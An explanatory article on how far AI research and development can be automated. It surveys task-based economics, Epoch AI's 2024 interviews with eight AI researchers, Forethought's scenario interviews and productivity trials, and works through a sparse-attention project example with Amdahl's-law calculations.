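# Which AI research tasks can be automated: interviews, task lists, benchmarks and company measurements

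## AI research as a list of tasks

AI research and development is the work of improving AI systems, from choosing a question to reporting a result. It includes engineering and safety research as well as the invention of new methods. AI systems already do part of this work. If they did much more of it, AI might start to improve very quickly. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives this possibility as a reason to forecast when AI could take over each part.

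It is hard to say whether AI can do the job of an AI researcher as a whole. A researcher may spend the morning fixing a crashed program and the afternoon deciding which project to drop, and AI may be good at one and poor at the other. Several groups have therefore divided the job into a list of tasks and asked about each task separately. Such a list is called a task taxonomy, and the method comes from labour economics.

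### Why economists count tasks

Economists who study automation usually analyze it by task, meaning any piece of work that produces an output, such as performing a calculation or moving an object. David Owen and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explain why in their 2023 review, *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation*. Technology has dramatically changed the daily work of secretaries and software engineers without eliminating either occupation.

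The estimated share of jobs at risk of automation also depends on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the tasks within them. In 2013, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers which occupations machines could take over, and estimated from their answers that about half of US employment was at high risk. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues adjusted those scores to account for the different tasks that people in the same occupation do, and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

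Automation can take three forms. In full automation, technology does the whole task. In partial automation, a person still does the task but finishes it faster. In deskilling, the task needs less skill than before, so less experienced people can do it well.

Epoch AI's review gives examples of full automation, partial automation and deskilling. After Google introduced AI translation in 2016 and 2017, the value of online translators' work in the affected language pairs fell by about 30% relative to other pairs. The fall was in routine translation, which suggests full automation, although nobody knows how much correcting the customers then did themselves. Google's programmers finished each round of coding 6% faster with a tool that completed their code, which is partial automation. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 14%, and this counts as deskilling because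 nearly all of the gain went to the weaker and less experienced agents. The equivalent in AI research would be a newcomer using AI to write fast code for AI chips, which once took a specialist.

The effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks are automated, as well as how many. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to automation. In this example, if those are the expert tasks, output per worker rises while the average expertise in the job falls.

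Manning warns in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* that an AI system able to do most of a worker's individual tasks may still be unable to replace the worker, because real jobs tie tasks together through context and dealings with other people. A new technology can also make old tasks irrelevant without automating them. For example, electric light replaced gas lamps, so nobody needed a machine to light them.

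### O\*NET and the AI researcher

Most of the economic studies take their tasks from the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET lists 1,016 occupational titles and has data on the tasks, skills and tools for 923 of them. Economists have used it to estimate the number of American workers whom language models could affect, and how AI might change economic growth.

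O\*NET OnLine's closest match to an AI researcher is *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, an occupation with 40,300 US employees in 2024 and a list of 15 tasks. The first task, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software," covers both fixing a typo in a script and inventing a new kind of neural network. Six of the tasks are managerial, such as approving budgets, taking part in staffing decisions and directing the daily operations of departments. None of the 15 mentions an experiment, a dataset or training a model. Machine learning appears only further down the page, among the software tools.

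If AI systems became excellent at debugging training code but stayed poor at choosing research questions, someone rating the 15 tasks would have to record both facts under the same task, and a middling score would hide the difference. Denain, Kwon and Ho make a similar criticism in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). They acknowledge that a database of the entire US economy could hardly be more detailed about such a small, new job, and they offer their own list of over sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5.

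### Scoring tasks for machine learning

In an earlier study, *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) rated all the work in O\*NET for how well it suited machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve at a task through experience. Workers on a crowdsourcing platform rated 2,069 general work activities against 23 statements, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers then applied the scores to 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations. One criterion was whether people could measure a task's actions and outputs well enough for a machine to learn the connection between them.

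Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9, and massage therapists lowest, at 2.78. Most occupations scored close to the average of 3.47. The standard deviation was only 0.11 across occupations, compared with 0.31 across individual tasks. Nearly every job included both suitable and unsuitable tasks, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected employers to redesign jobs more often than abolish them. The ratings covered only technical feasibility, not cost, law or custom.

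Ratings of this kind have a weak record. Among the AI-focused ratings that Epoch AI compared, even the closest pair, which included the 2018 rubric, shared only 8% of their variance across occupations. Owen estimates that ratings and similar methods explained perhaps 1 to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages in earlier waves of automation. Job advertisements provide some evidence in the ratings' favour. Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2020 that companies with more AI-exposed work advertised more AI jobs and fewer exposed jobs, but the finding was less robust with the 2018 rubric than with two rival ratings.

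In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) tested the 2018 rubric and other scores against US records of unemployment benefits from 2010 to 2020. The best single score explained 10.7% of the variation in workers' risk of unemployment. All the scores together, including older ones for computers and robots, explained 29.8%. Adding the scores to a model of skills, state and year improved its predictions of wages by only about 8%, but improved its predictions of each occupation's share of employment much more. The records end before the release of ChatGPT, so the test mostly covers older technology.

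Newer ratings concentrate on language models. In the most cited set, from 2023, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed to AI if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. When another team had three newer models apply the same rubric, average exposure varied by a factor of 3.6, according to *AI Exposure Scores* by Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026). The same paper describes a measure by Dominski and Lee in which a 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. But the Yale Budget Lab found no evidence that language models affect US employment or wages, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*. If the effects so far are small, even a perfect rating of what AI can do would predict little about employment or wages.

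A more basic problem for AI research is that, as Owen points out, ratings across the whole economy cannot be used to estimate when AI could do half of the researcher-hours that go into a leading language model.

### What AI could do and what it does

Automatability is how easily AI could do a task, while the automation level is how much of the task AI does now. People often mistake a study of one for a study of the other.

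What economists call "exposure" is a form of automatability. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of US occupations, counts a task as exposed if a current AI system could halve the time it takes, even in a workplace that has not adopted AI. If AI tools could write a company's confidential code well but the company forbids their use, the task has high automatability and an automation level of zero. A task can also have low automatability and a high automation level, as when a hurried team gives AI a task that it does badly.

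Two of the main studies of AI research differ in the same way. Owen asked researchers in 2024 which of their tasks AI might automate within five years, whereas the 0 to 5 scale in Epoch AI's task list measures what AI does now, so a confident forecast and a low rating for the same task can both be right.

### Checkability, compute cost and judgment

Checkability is how easily and reliably a person or program can tell whether a piece of work is good. It matters because an AI system can attempt a checkable task many times and keep the attempt that passes, without anyone having to read the failures. The 2018 rubric's requirement for measurable outputs was an early version of the same idea.

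A task's compute requirement is the processor time needed to do the task or test its result, and it limits the number of attempts. A completely reliable test can still occupy hundreds of chips for a week, and faster programmers would not shorten that time.

Judgment, which researchers often call research taste, means choosing well where people have no agreed test for the right choice. A task can be hard to check without requiring judgment. For example, a bug that shows up once in a thousand runs is very hard to check for, but the program either contains it or does not. A team choosing between two promising projects has no such fact to look up when it decides.

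Task ratings measure judgment poorly. Lund and colleagues argue that nobody can score judgment outside a particular workplace. The three newer models differed most on supervisory roles and on jobs that combine mental and physical work.

### One project in eight steps

A research project might aim to reduce the computation a language model needs to process long documents. At each word, such a model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on all the earlier words, weighted by relevance. Sparse attention limits this to some of the earlier words, such as the nearest thousand. In a text of 32,000 words, full attention compares about 512 million pairs of words, and a thousand-word window cuts this to about 32 million. The model may lose information it needs, so researchers have to retrain and test it.

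Owen showed eight AI researchers a version of this project that starts from existing code and a trained model, and five thought an AI that could do such work would speed up AI research significantly. One suggested scoring the project in perhaps 15 steps, so that partial success would count. The table uses eight steps, which are enough to show the differences. Its hours are illustrative guesses for a mid-sized model, and its marks are equally rough. A processor-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

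| Step | Person-hours (illustrative) | Processor-hours (illustrative) | Checkability | Compute cost | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the idea | 10 | 0 | Low | Low to do, high to test | High |
| 2. Read earlier work and pick a sparse pattern | 15 | 0 | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 3. Plan the experiment | 8 | 0 | Low | Low | High |
| 4. Write the first working code | 20 | 5 | High | Low | Low |
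| 5. Debug the code and make it fast | 25 | 50 | High for speed, lower for silent errors | Low | Low |
| 6. Retrain the model and watch the run | 10 | 2,000 | Medium | High | Low |
| 7. Test the model and interpret the results | 20 | 200 | High for scores, low for interpretation | Medium | High |
| 8. Write up the results | 20 | 0 | Medium | Low | Medium |

The first working code is the easiest part to check. If the programmer widens the window until it covers the whole text, sparse attention must give the same output as full attention, apart from rounding, and a program can confirm this in minutes. Choosing the idea takes ten hours and no processor time, but nobody learns whether the choice was good until the model has been retrained and tested. Even then, the result is hard to interpret, because a bad score could come from sparse attention itself or from a remaining error in the code.

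Steps 4 and 5 take 45 of the 128 person-hours. An AI system that did both without help would leave 83 hours of human work, so a researcher with enough chips could finish about one and a half times as many projects of this kind. Each project would still need 2,255 processor-hours, or nearly twelve days on eight chips.

There are four kinds of evidence about how much of such a project AI can do. In interviews, researchers describe their work and predict which parts AI will take over. For expert task lists, analysts divide the work into tasks and rate each one. For benchmarks, testers give AI agents a fixed set of tasks and score the results the same way each time. AI agents are systems that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor. Finally, AI companies measure how much of their research AI already does and how much more their staff get done with it.

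## Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with eight researchers

In August 2024 Epoch AI published Owen's study of how AI researchers view the automation of their own work. It was one of the first detailed studies of the subject, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, funded it. Earlier surveys had asked researchers when AI would be able to do their jobs, and the answers ranged from years to centuries. To find out why they differed so much, Owen interviewed eight researchers at length.

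### Participants and method

Owen looked for machine learning researchers and engineers who had published at leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or who had similar experience. He focused on people who had invented new architectures or training algorithms, improved models after their main training, or helped build large models. He found them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals, and invited them directly.

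Three of the eight researchers worked at large industry AI labs, or had until recently. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four had experience developing leading language models, three of them mainly in training and one in evaluation. The other four worked on architectures and algorithms, on improvements after training, or on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Two of the eight were mainly managers. The study refers to them as P1 to P8.

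Each interview lasted an hour and had two parts. In the first, participants described a typical working day and their main tasks, and predicted which of those tasks AI might automate in the next five years. In the second, they looked at two tasks for testing AI agents and estimated how much of their time an AI could save if it could do such work. The script allowed 10 to 20 minutes for the predictions and 20 to 40 for the test tasks. Both test tasks were engineering problems, but they probably did not steer the predictions towards engineering, because participants saw them only afterwards.

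Owen then used thematic analysis, a common method for interviews that involves labeling each answer by theme and looking for themes that recur. He started with the answers to single questions, keeping track of who had said what, then went back through the material to add the answers to follow-up questions. This produced general statements with counts of how many participants had made them. The task list came from participants' descriptions of their work, and the ratings summarize what they said about it, not scores they gave to each task.

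### The workflow and its ratings

Participants described research as a loop. A researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it and analyzes the results, which suggest the next hypothesis. Smaller loops run inside larger ones. For example, someone testing a new architecture may get a strange result, guess at the cause and run a quick experiment to check the guess. Owen took the outline of this loop from an earlier benchmark paper by Huang and colleagues and divided its four stages into eight tasks.

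| Stage | Task | Ease of automation | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Unclear | Participants disagree on how formulaic it is; advisers already delegate some of it |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Easier | Coding assistants will probably keep improving; the task takes a lot of time |
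| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Unclear | Progress so far is unclear, and opinions differ on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier | Fixes are easier to verify, so reliability matters less; even simple fixes are valuable |
| Running experiments | Organizing distributed training | Unclear | Training data lacks many of the details, which may or may not be a major obstacle |
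| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability; the task takes a lot of time |
| Analyzing results | Analyzing results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning in new situations, and high reliability |

High-level planning means choosing a research direction and thinking of ways to improve a system. Six participants considered planning and hypothesis creation extremely important, although these seem to take little dedicated time. P3 pointed out that a poor choice of topic affects the whole project. Detailed planning turns the direction into specific experiments. P4 described designing an experiment with two possible outcomes, each supporting a different hypothesis. A senior adviser often supplies the direction, and a junior researcher works out the details. This division of labour might make it easier to give the junior researcher's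 work to AI, but participants disagreed about that.

Prototype engineering produces the first working version of an experiment. P3 starts with something very simple and gradually adds complexity. Performance engineering improves something measurable about code that already works, such as its speed or memory use. Debugging includes reproducing an error, finding the cause and correcting the code. P3 expected to need about five rounds of debugging for one fairly complex training method. All eight participants said engineering and debugging were important and could take a lot of time.

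Organizing distributed training means dividing chips among jobs and getting many chips to work together. P4 kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments for this. Monitoring means watching for failed jobs and faulty hardware while a model trains. Only two participants distinguished organizing from monitoring, and those who ran small experiments barely mentioned either, so there is little evidence for either rating. In the last stage, a researcher decides whether the results support the hypothesis. P2 described looking through a model's wrong answers for the one behaviour that caused most of them.

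Six participants also talked about communication, and seven about studying other people's work. The study did not rate either activity, so it does not assess two steps of the sparse attention project described earlier, reading earlier work and writing up the results.

Participants cited ease of verification as a reason to expect automation only when discussing debugging. It could equally have applied to performance engineering, since a timer shows whether new code is faster and comparing its output with the old code's shows whether anything has changed. But participants were unsure whether AI could reason well enough to find the improvement. To write faster code for AI chips, for example, P1 had to work out how the hardware was designed. A speed test would not supply that knowledge, though it would identify failed attempts.

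The reasons for all three "easier" ratings also rely partly on payoff, so the ratings don't measure only how easy the tasks are to automate. If a task takes a lot of time, automating it is more valuable but no easier.

### Five obstacles

Participants named five obstacles to automation. Four participants raised reliability, and four raised open-ended planning, the ability to reach a goal without being told how. P6 gave the example of telling an agent to raise a model's score from 75% to 80% by any method it could find. For each of these two obstacles, two of the four participants who raised it expected substantial improvement within five years.

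Three participants raised long-context reasoning, which means using a large amount of material at once, such as an entire codebase. One of the three expected substantial improvement. AI companies were already advertising models that could take in millions of words, but P2 objected that taking in a long text is different from being able to use it.

Deep reasoning and novelty had two mentions each, and nobody who raised them expected substantial improvement. Deep reasoning includes following the effects of one design decision through many connected parts of a system. P1 gave the example of designing software that suits both deep learning and the hardware it runs on, and found GPT-4's reasoning too shallow for it (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time). Novelty is a problem because AI does poorly on tasks far from its training data. P6 mentioned new training methods that had never worked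 on small models but did work on very large ones. Even routine work can be missing from the training data if nobody writes it down. P5 spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters that a research paper would not normally describe.

Open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty are needed mainly for creating hypotheses and analyzing results, which is why high-level planning and analysis are rated "harder". All eight participants thought coding and debugging would be easier for AI.

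Two participants said that even if an agent wrote perfect code, researchers who had not studied the details of an experiment might not understand it well enough to interpret the results or think of the next hypothesis. P8 believed that good research requires writing the code for a new idea and noticing every decision along the way.

### When checking cancels the time saved

All four participants who discussed reliability argued that if an AI system often makes mistakes, someone has to inspect its work, and the inspection may take as much time as the AI saved. P2 had found that AI-written code contained errors that took time to debug, and that AI was worse than a human engineer at explaining what the code was meant to do. P5 described an agent that implements a method from a paper, tests it and reports that the method failed. The researcher then has to find out whether the method is bad or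 the agent made a mistake.

Suppose that a task takes H minutes by hand and that reviewing an AI's attempt takes R minutes. The attempt is good enough with probability w, and if it is not, the person does the whole task by hand. Ignoring the AI's own working time, the expected total is R + (1 − w)H minutes, so reviewing the attempt saves time only if w is greater than R/H. Debugging meets this condition more easily when a programmer can rerun the code and see at once whether the error is gone, because R is then very small.

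*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, estimates how much time experts would save by reviewing an AI's attempt at a task before doing it themselves. The tasks come from 44 occupations and are not specific to AI research. On a set of 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, so the AI had to succeed more than 27% of the time to save any time. GPT-4o, a model from the year of the interviews, beat the human expert's work on 12.5% of attempts, and using it would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and would have made them 1.12 times as fast, although it produced its attempts about 90 times faster than a person. The calculation sets a strict standard for both models because the expert discards any attempt that is worse than human work.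 When graders looked again at GPT-5's losing attempts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that if people kept checking everything, review time alone would limit GPT-5's speed-up on these tasks to 3.6 times, even if the model were flawless. People can avoid this limit by skipping the review, but then they miss errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts. It let none through when he gave the true rate.

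*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on 246 tasks from developers' own projects. The researchers chose at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for responses, so reviewing and cleaning up was only part of the time that using AI took.

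The result may no longer hold. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part as they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason.

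### Predictions to 2029

Owen divided the participants into three groups by their outlook for the next five years. Two were pessimistic and thought that AI would help with easier software engineering but do little for research. One of them, P1, called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% from a coding assistant "pretty optimistic". Four were somewhat optimistic, expecting better and better assistants but little full automation. The other two were extremely optimistic and predicted that researchers would describe an experiment in ordinary language and an agent would write the code and run it. Judging by how these two said they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their current work. Most participants stressed that they had low confidence in their predictions.

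The researchers disagreed mostly about timing, since all eight expected engineering tasks to drive automation. By September 2026, with three years of the forecast period left, some staff at leading AI companies were delegating all their coding to AI, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

Three participants suggested that a shortage of computing power could hold back automation even if AI was capable of the work. Agents need computing power to run, and much more if they train models in their own experiments. In the sparse attention project, a shortage of chips would mainly limit the retraining. An AI company might prefer to use its chips for its researchers' experiments or for larger models. Participants also mentioned other practical problems, such as connecting agents to a company's code, but thought engineers would probably solve those.

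### Reactions to two test tasks

Owen took the two test tasks from ongoing work on evaluating AI agents. Both resembled real research tasks. They were too hard for the AI systems of 2024, but easier than an unsolved research problem.

The first, a version of the sparse attention project, was very close to P4's job. P4 had spent at least a month implementing different versions of sparse attention from published papers. P4 was one of the five participants who expected a large effect on their work if an agent could do such tasks alone, and said that "60% of my time would be automated".

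The other three expected little effect. P8 thought the coding was not very complex and estimated the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". The sceptics mostly felt that research depends on harder and more open-ended work. P7, who was generally optimistic, worried that an agent might succeed only because its training data contained similar code, which would make it less useful for new ideas.

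The second task was to fix a bug in a program that uses CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. CUDA can send work to a chip in several queues, called streams, which run at the same time. If one stream reads a result before another has finished writing it, the program goes wrong. Six of the eight participants expected that an agent able to fix such bugs would meaningfully speed up AI research. P3 estimated that debugging, counted as everything after the code first fails, took about 70% of coding time.

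P8 objected that the worst bugs produce no error message. The code runs, and P8 can see mathematically that the results are wrong, but the cause is very hard to find. P8 said an AI that could find such bugs would be "infinitely more useful". But three participants thought that help with even relatively easy bugs could make a significant difference. P5 wanted an AI to fix the simple errors, so that they no longer slowed the work down, and to suggest what to try next on the others.

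The two participants who were pessimistic about the next five years also doubted that success on the test tasks would speed up research much. They may have expected the same technical progress as everyone else and disagreed only about its effect on research. P1 thought the effect depended on whether AI assisted researchers or replaced them, and that only replacement could suddenly accelerate research. Most participants did not expect this to happen soon. In a shorter account of the study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen adds that six of the eight doubted AI would reach the level of the test tasks in the near future.

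Participants also suggested better tests. Four wanted many versions of each task, at different levels of difficulty, so that an agent could not score well just because one version happened to resemble its training data. Two wanted to measure reliability, for example by comparing an agent's average attempt with its best. Five would have preferred to measure how much more researchers get done with AI tools. As harder tests, participants proposed having an agent improve a model's performance by any available means, or predict the behaviour of a large model from small experiments.

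### From hours saved to faster research

Under P4's estimate of 60%, the other 40% of the work would still take as long as before. If AI did its share instantly and perfectly, P4 would finish a ten-week project in four weeks, so the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If checking the AI's work uses up a third of the time saved, the project takes six weeks, and the speed-up falls to about 1.7.

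This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 described the limits of speeding up a computer by adding processors. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. For P4, with checking included, p is 0.6 and s is 3, because work that took 60% of P4's time would take only 20%. For P8, if the sparse attention task took three days of a sixty-day project, p would be 0.05, and even an AI that did the task instantly would make P8 only about 5% faster. Both estimates could be accurate, since the two participants do different work.

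*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that the law also implies that each further step of automation gives a larger speed-up than the last. Automating the first 20% of a job makes the work at most 1.25 times as fast. Going from 60% to 80% raises the maximum from 2.5 times to 5, and going from 80% to 90% raises it to 10. If planning and analysis are the last tasks left to people, they will largely determine how fast AI research can go.

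The formula assumes the steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to AI-assisted hardware design, notes that real work is less orderly. Faster coding may save no time if the code would have been ready before the next required review anyway. The same can happen in AI research when finished code has to wait for available chips.

It also assumes that people do the same amount of work as before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes people instead using AI to take on more routine work in the same time. P4 might test ten versions of sparse attention instead of three. The project would take just as long, but P4 would learn more from it. For a similar reason, one participant warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the time saved.

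### What eight interviews can show

A few interviews are usually enough to find the most common views in a group. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes a study of 60 interviews in which 70% of the themes had come up by the sixth. It also cites a calculation that a view shared by 55% of a population has a more than 99% chance of coming up in six interviews. Rare views are much easier to miss. By the same method, a view that one researcher in ten holds has a 43% chance of not coming up in eight interviews.

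Eight interviews is slightly fewer than usual. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022), a systematic review, found that new themes generally stopped appearing after 9 to 17 interviews, especially if the participants were similar to each other. The eight AI researchers ranged from graduate students to managers, so more interviews might well have revealed more obstacles or tasks.

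The head counts are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Even in a random sample, five out of eight would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 24% to 91%, so the difference between five people for sparse attention and six for debugging is meaningless. Owen also recruited partly through his contacts and their referrals, so the sample was not random.

The counts for the five obstacles need particular care because they come from open questions. Guest and colleagues note that people who do not mention a theme have not necessarily rejected it. Only two participants raised novelty, but the other six might have agreed if asked.

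The estimates of time saved are weaker still. Owen calls them approximate and speculative, and suggests measuring researchers' time with screen recordings instead. In the trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues, developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had slowed them down. The developers were at least judging tools they had just used, whereas P4 had to imagine an agent that did not yet exist.

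The participants based their views of AI on GPT-4 and similar models, so the obstacles they described and their forecasts may have dated quickly. Their descriptions of the work depend less on the models of the time. Bugs without error messages are hard to find whoever writes the code, and a poor choice of topic still wastes the effort that follows. But as AI takes over more of the coding, researchers in P4's position will spend a larger share of the week on planning, checking and analysis, and the 60% estimate will no longer apply.

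## Other interviews and surveys of AI researchers

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked what would still limit progress if AI had already taken over all of researchers' tasks, whereas Owen asked researchers which tasks it might take over. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the results a year later in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

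### A company with 900 times the labour

Participants had to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee of their company. Each copy had the employee's abilities and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much mental labour as before. The copies could do anything a person can do with a computer and the internet. They came with their own chips to run on, but the supply of chips for experiments and training grew only as fast as it had in recent years.

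Each participant first chose a real project that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would take in this company. They then made the same estimate for AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from about 2 to 20 times the normal speed, and they stressed that they were very unsure.

The estimates are so far below 900 because experiments would not run any faster. Most participants named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

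The sparse attention project shows how this works. Its 128 person-hours fill 16 working days, or about 22 days with weekends, and its 2,255 processor-hours take nearly 12 days on eight chips, so the project takes about 34 days if nothing overlaps. One copy, thinking 30 times as fast and never stopping, would finish the human work in just over four hours, but the chips would still need nearly 12 days, so the project would go less than three times as fast. The other 29 copies could save at most another four hours, and might not save even that. One participant warned that extra workers can slow a project down by making work for each other, such as code to review.

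The scenario made this answer likely, because chips will almost certainly run short if labour grows 900-fold overnight and the supply of chips stays the same. Participants pointed out that a real company would use some of the new labour to get more chips, by designing better ones or by earning the money to buy them.

The study's appendix lists each participant's estimates. The table's figures for overall progress compare how long a given amount of progress would normally take with how long it would take in the scenario. The gains from bug-free, better-designed and smaller experiments apply only to the experimental part of a project.

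| Researcher | Own past project | AI progress overall | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better use of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 1.5× for 3 years of progress, 2–2.5× for 10, 3× for 30 | 30% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× for 5 years | 1.5–2× | Less than from no bugs | More than from no bugs | About the same as from no bugs |
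| 3 | 8–11×, possibly far more | 20× for 60 years | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 10× | 10× for 3 years, 2.5–3.3× for 10 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "Massively speeds things up" | Little |
| 5 | No estimate | 3× for 3 years, 5–10× for 10 | 5% | 10–15% | 15–20% | 5% |

The participants also disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months, but ten years' worth to take three or four years. Researcher 5 expected progress to speed up over time. One participant argued that once the copies had found the easy improvements, better algorithms would bring smaller and smaller gains without more computing power. Another expected a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within 3 to 10 years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work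 leading to it.

### Small and large experiments

Participants expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones, because small experiments mostly take coding time. In the sparse attention project, the first working code takes 20 person-hours and 5 processor-hours. A copy that thinks 30 times as fast would write it in 40 minutes, and eight processors would test it in about 40 more, so this step would go roughly 16 times as fast. The retraining run takes 2,000 processor-hours, or more than ten days on the same eight processors, and faster thinking would not shorten it. Fixing bugs also saves little time on large runs, because researchers usually find most of the bugs in smaller trials first.

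A company could therefore try to replace large experiments with many small ones. But some methods work only on large models. One participant gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a researcher who had tested it only on small models might have dropped it. This helps explain why estimates of the gain from smaller experiments ranged from 5% to tenfold.

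Some improvements need little computing power at any scale. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, takes a small fraction of a company's computing power, and one participant thought a shortage of talent limited it more than a shortage of chips. The same participant expected abundant labour to lead to much better prompts and better software for running models as agents.

Participants also disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. One thought that even a near-perfect choice "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". One participant thought that many people are already very good at this, that noise in the results limits how good anyone can be, and that past experiments are a poor guide to future directions. Others expected large gains. One thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so the copies could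 advance much faster by running more of them. Another suggestion was that AI could read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

In the table, Researchers 1 and 5 put the gain from better-designed experiments at 10 to 15%, while Researchers 3 and 4 put it at two to five times. Part of the gap may come from the wording. One participant complained that "deciding what experiments to run" could mean several things, and choosing a research direction is a much bigger decision than choosing the settings for the next test. The interviewers also read out the four possible gains in the table to anyone who had not already raised them, so some participants may have estimated gains they would never have thought of unprompted.

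The scenario automates every task at once, so it cannot show which tasks are easier to automate. One participant thought AI was highly unlikely to match people at everything except speed, and expected it to be much better at some things and worse at others.

### Producing ideas and choosing among them

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on a larger set of interviews, which covered how automation might unfold, risks, and regulation. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the 25 were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

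Seventeen participants expected AI to master programming first and then gradually take on more of the research until it could run whole projects alone. When asked about obstacles, 11 mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Some of the 11 saw computing power as an engineering problem that further growth would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive progress. When discussing whether companies would release such AI, ten participants described a trade-off between using chips to serve customers and using them to run experiments.

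Computing power came up less often here than in Forethought's interviews, where most participants named it as the main constraint. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Field and colleagues asked about obstacles in general, while Forethought first asked people to imagine a company with almost unlimited labour.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Many of them said AI lacked creativity, but two thought it could easily produce large numbers of ideas and would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

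In the sparse attention project, an AI system could list a hundred ways to choose which earlier words a model should consult. Testing all hundred, with a model retrained for each, would take 220,000 processor-hours, or more than three years on eight chips. A researcher who could rule out 90 of them in advance would save nine tenths of that time. Choosing ideas well can therefore make up for a shortage of chips, while a company that chooses poorly can partly compensate by testing more ideas if it has enough chips.

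One PhD student in the study said selection might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine learning models tend to reproduce what is typical in their training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the valuable ideas. A company researcher was more optimistic, saying that once a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, people no longer have to, and the shortage of human time stops limiting progress. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and pictured a huge automated search through the settings that affect how well a model performs. Such a search needs a score to optimize, which a new research direction may not have.

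Field (2026) argues in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay published a year after the interviews, that AI will improve faster at AI research than in other fields. Field's reasons include that developers can check automatically whether code works, and that the engineers who build AI are better at judging research than poetry. But the essay's test for code, "it runs or it doesn't", is too simple for research code. P8 in Owen's study complained about code that runs and gives wrong results. Field also acknowledges that no answer key shows which scientific hypotheses will turn out to be promising.

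### Companies and universities

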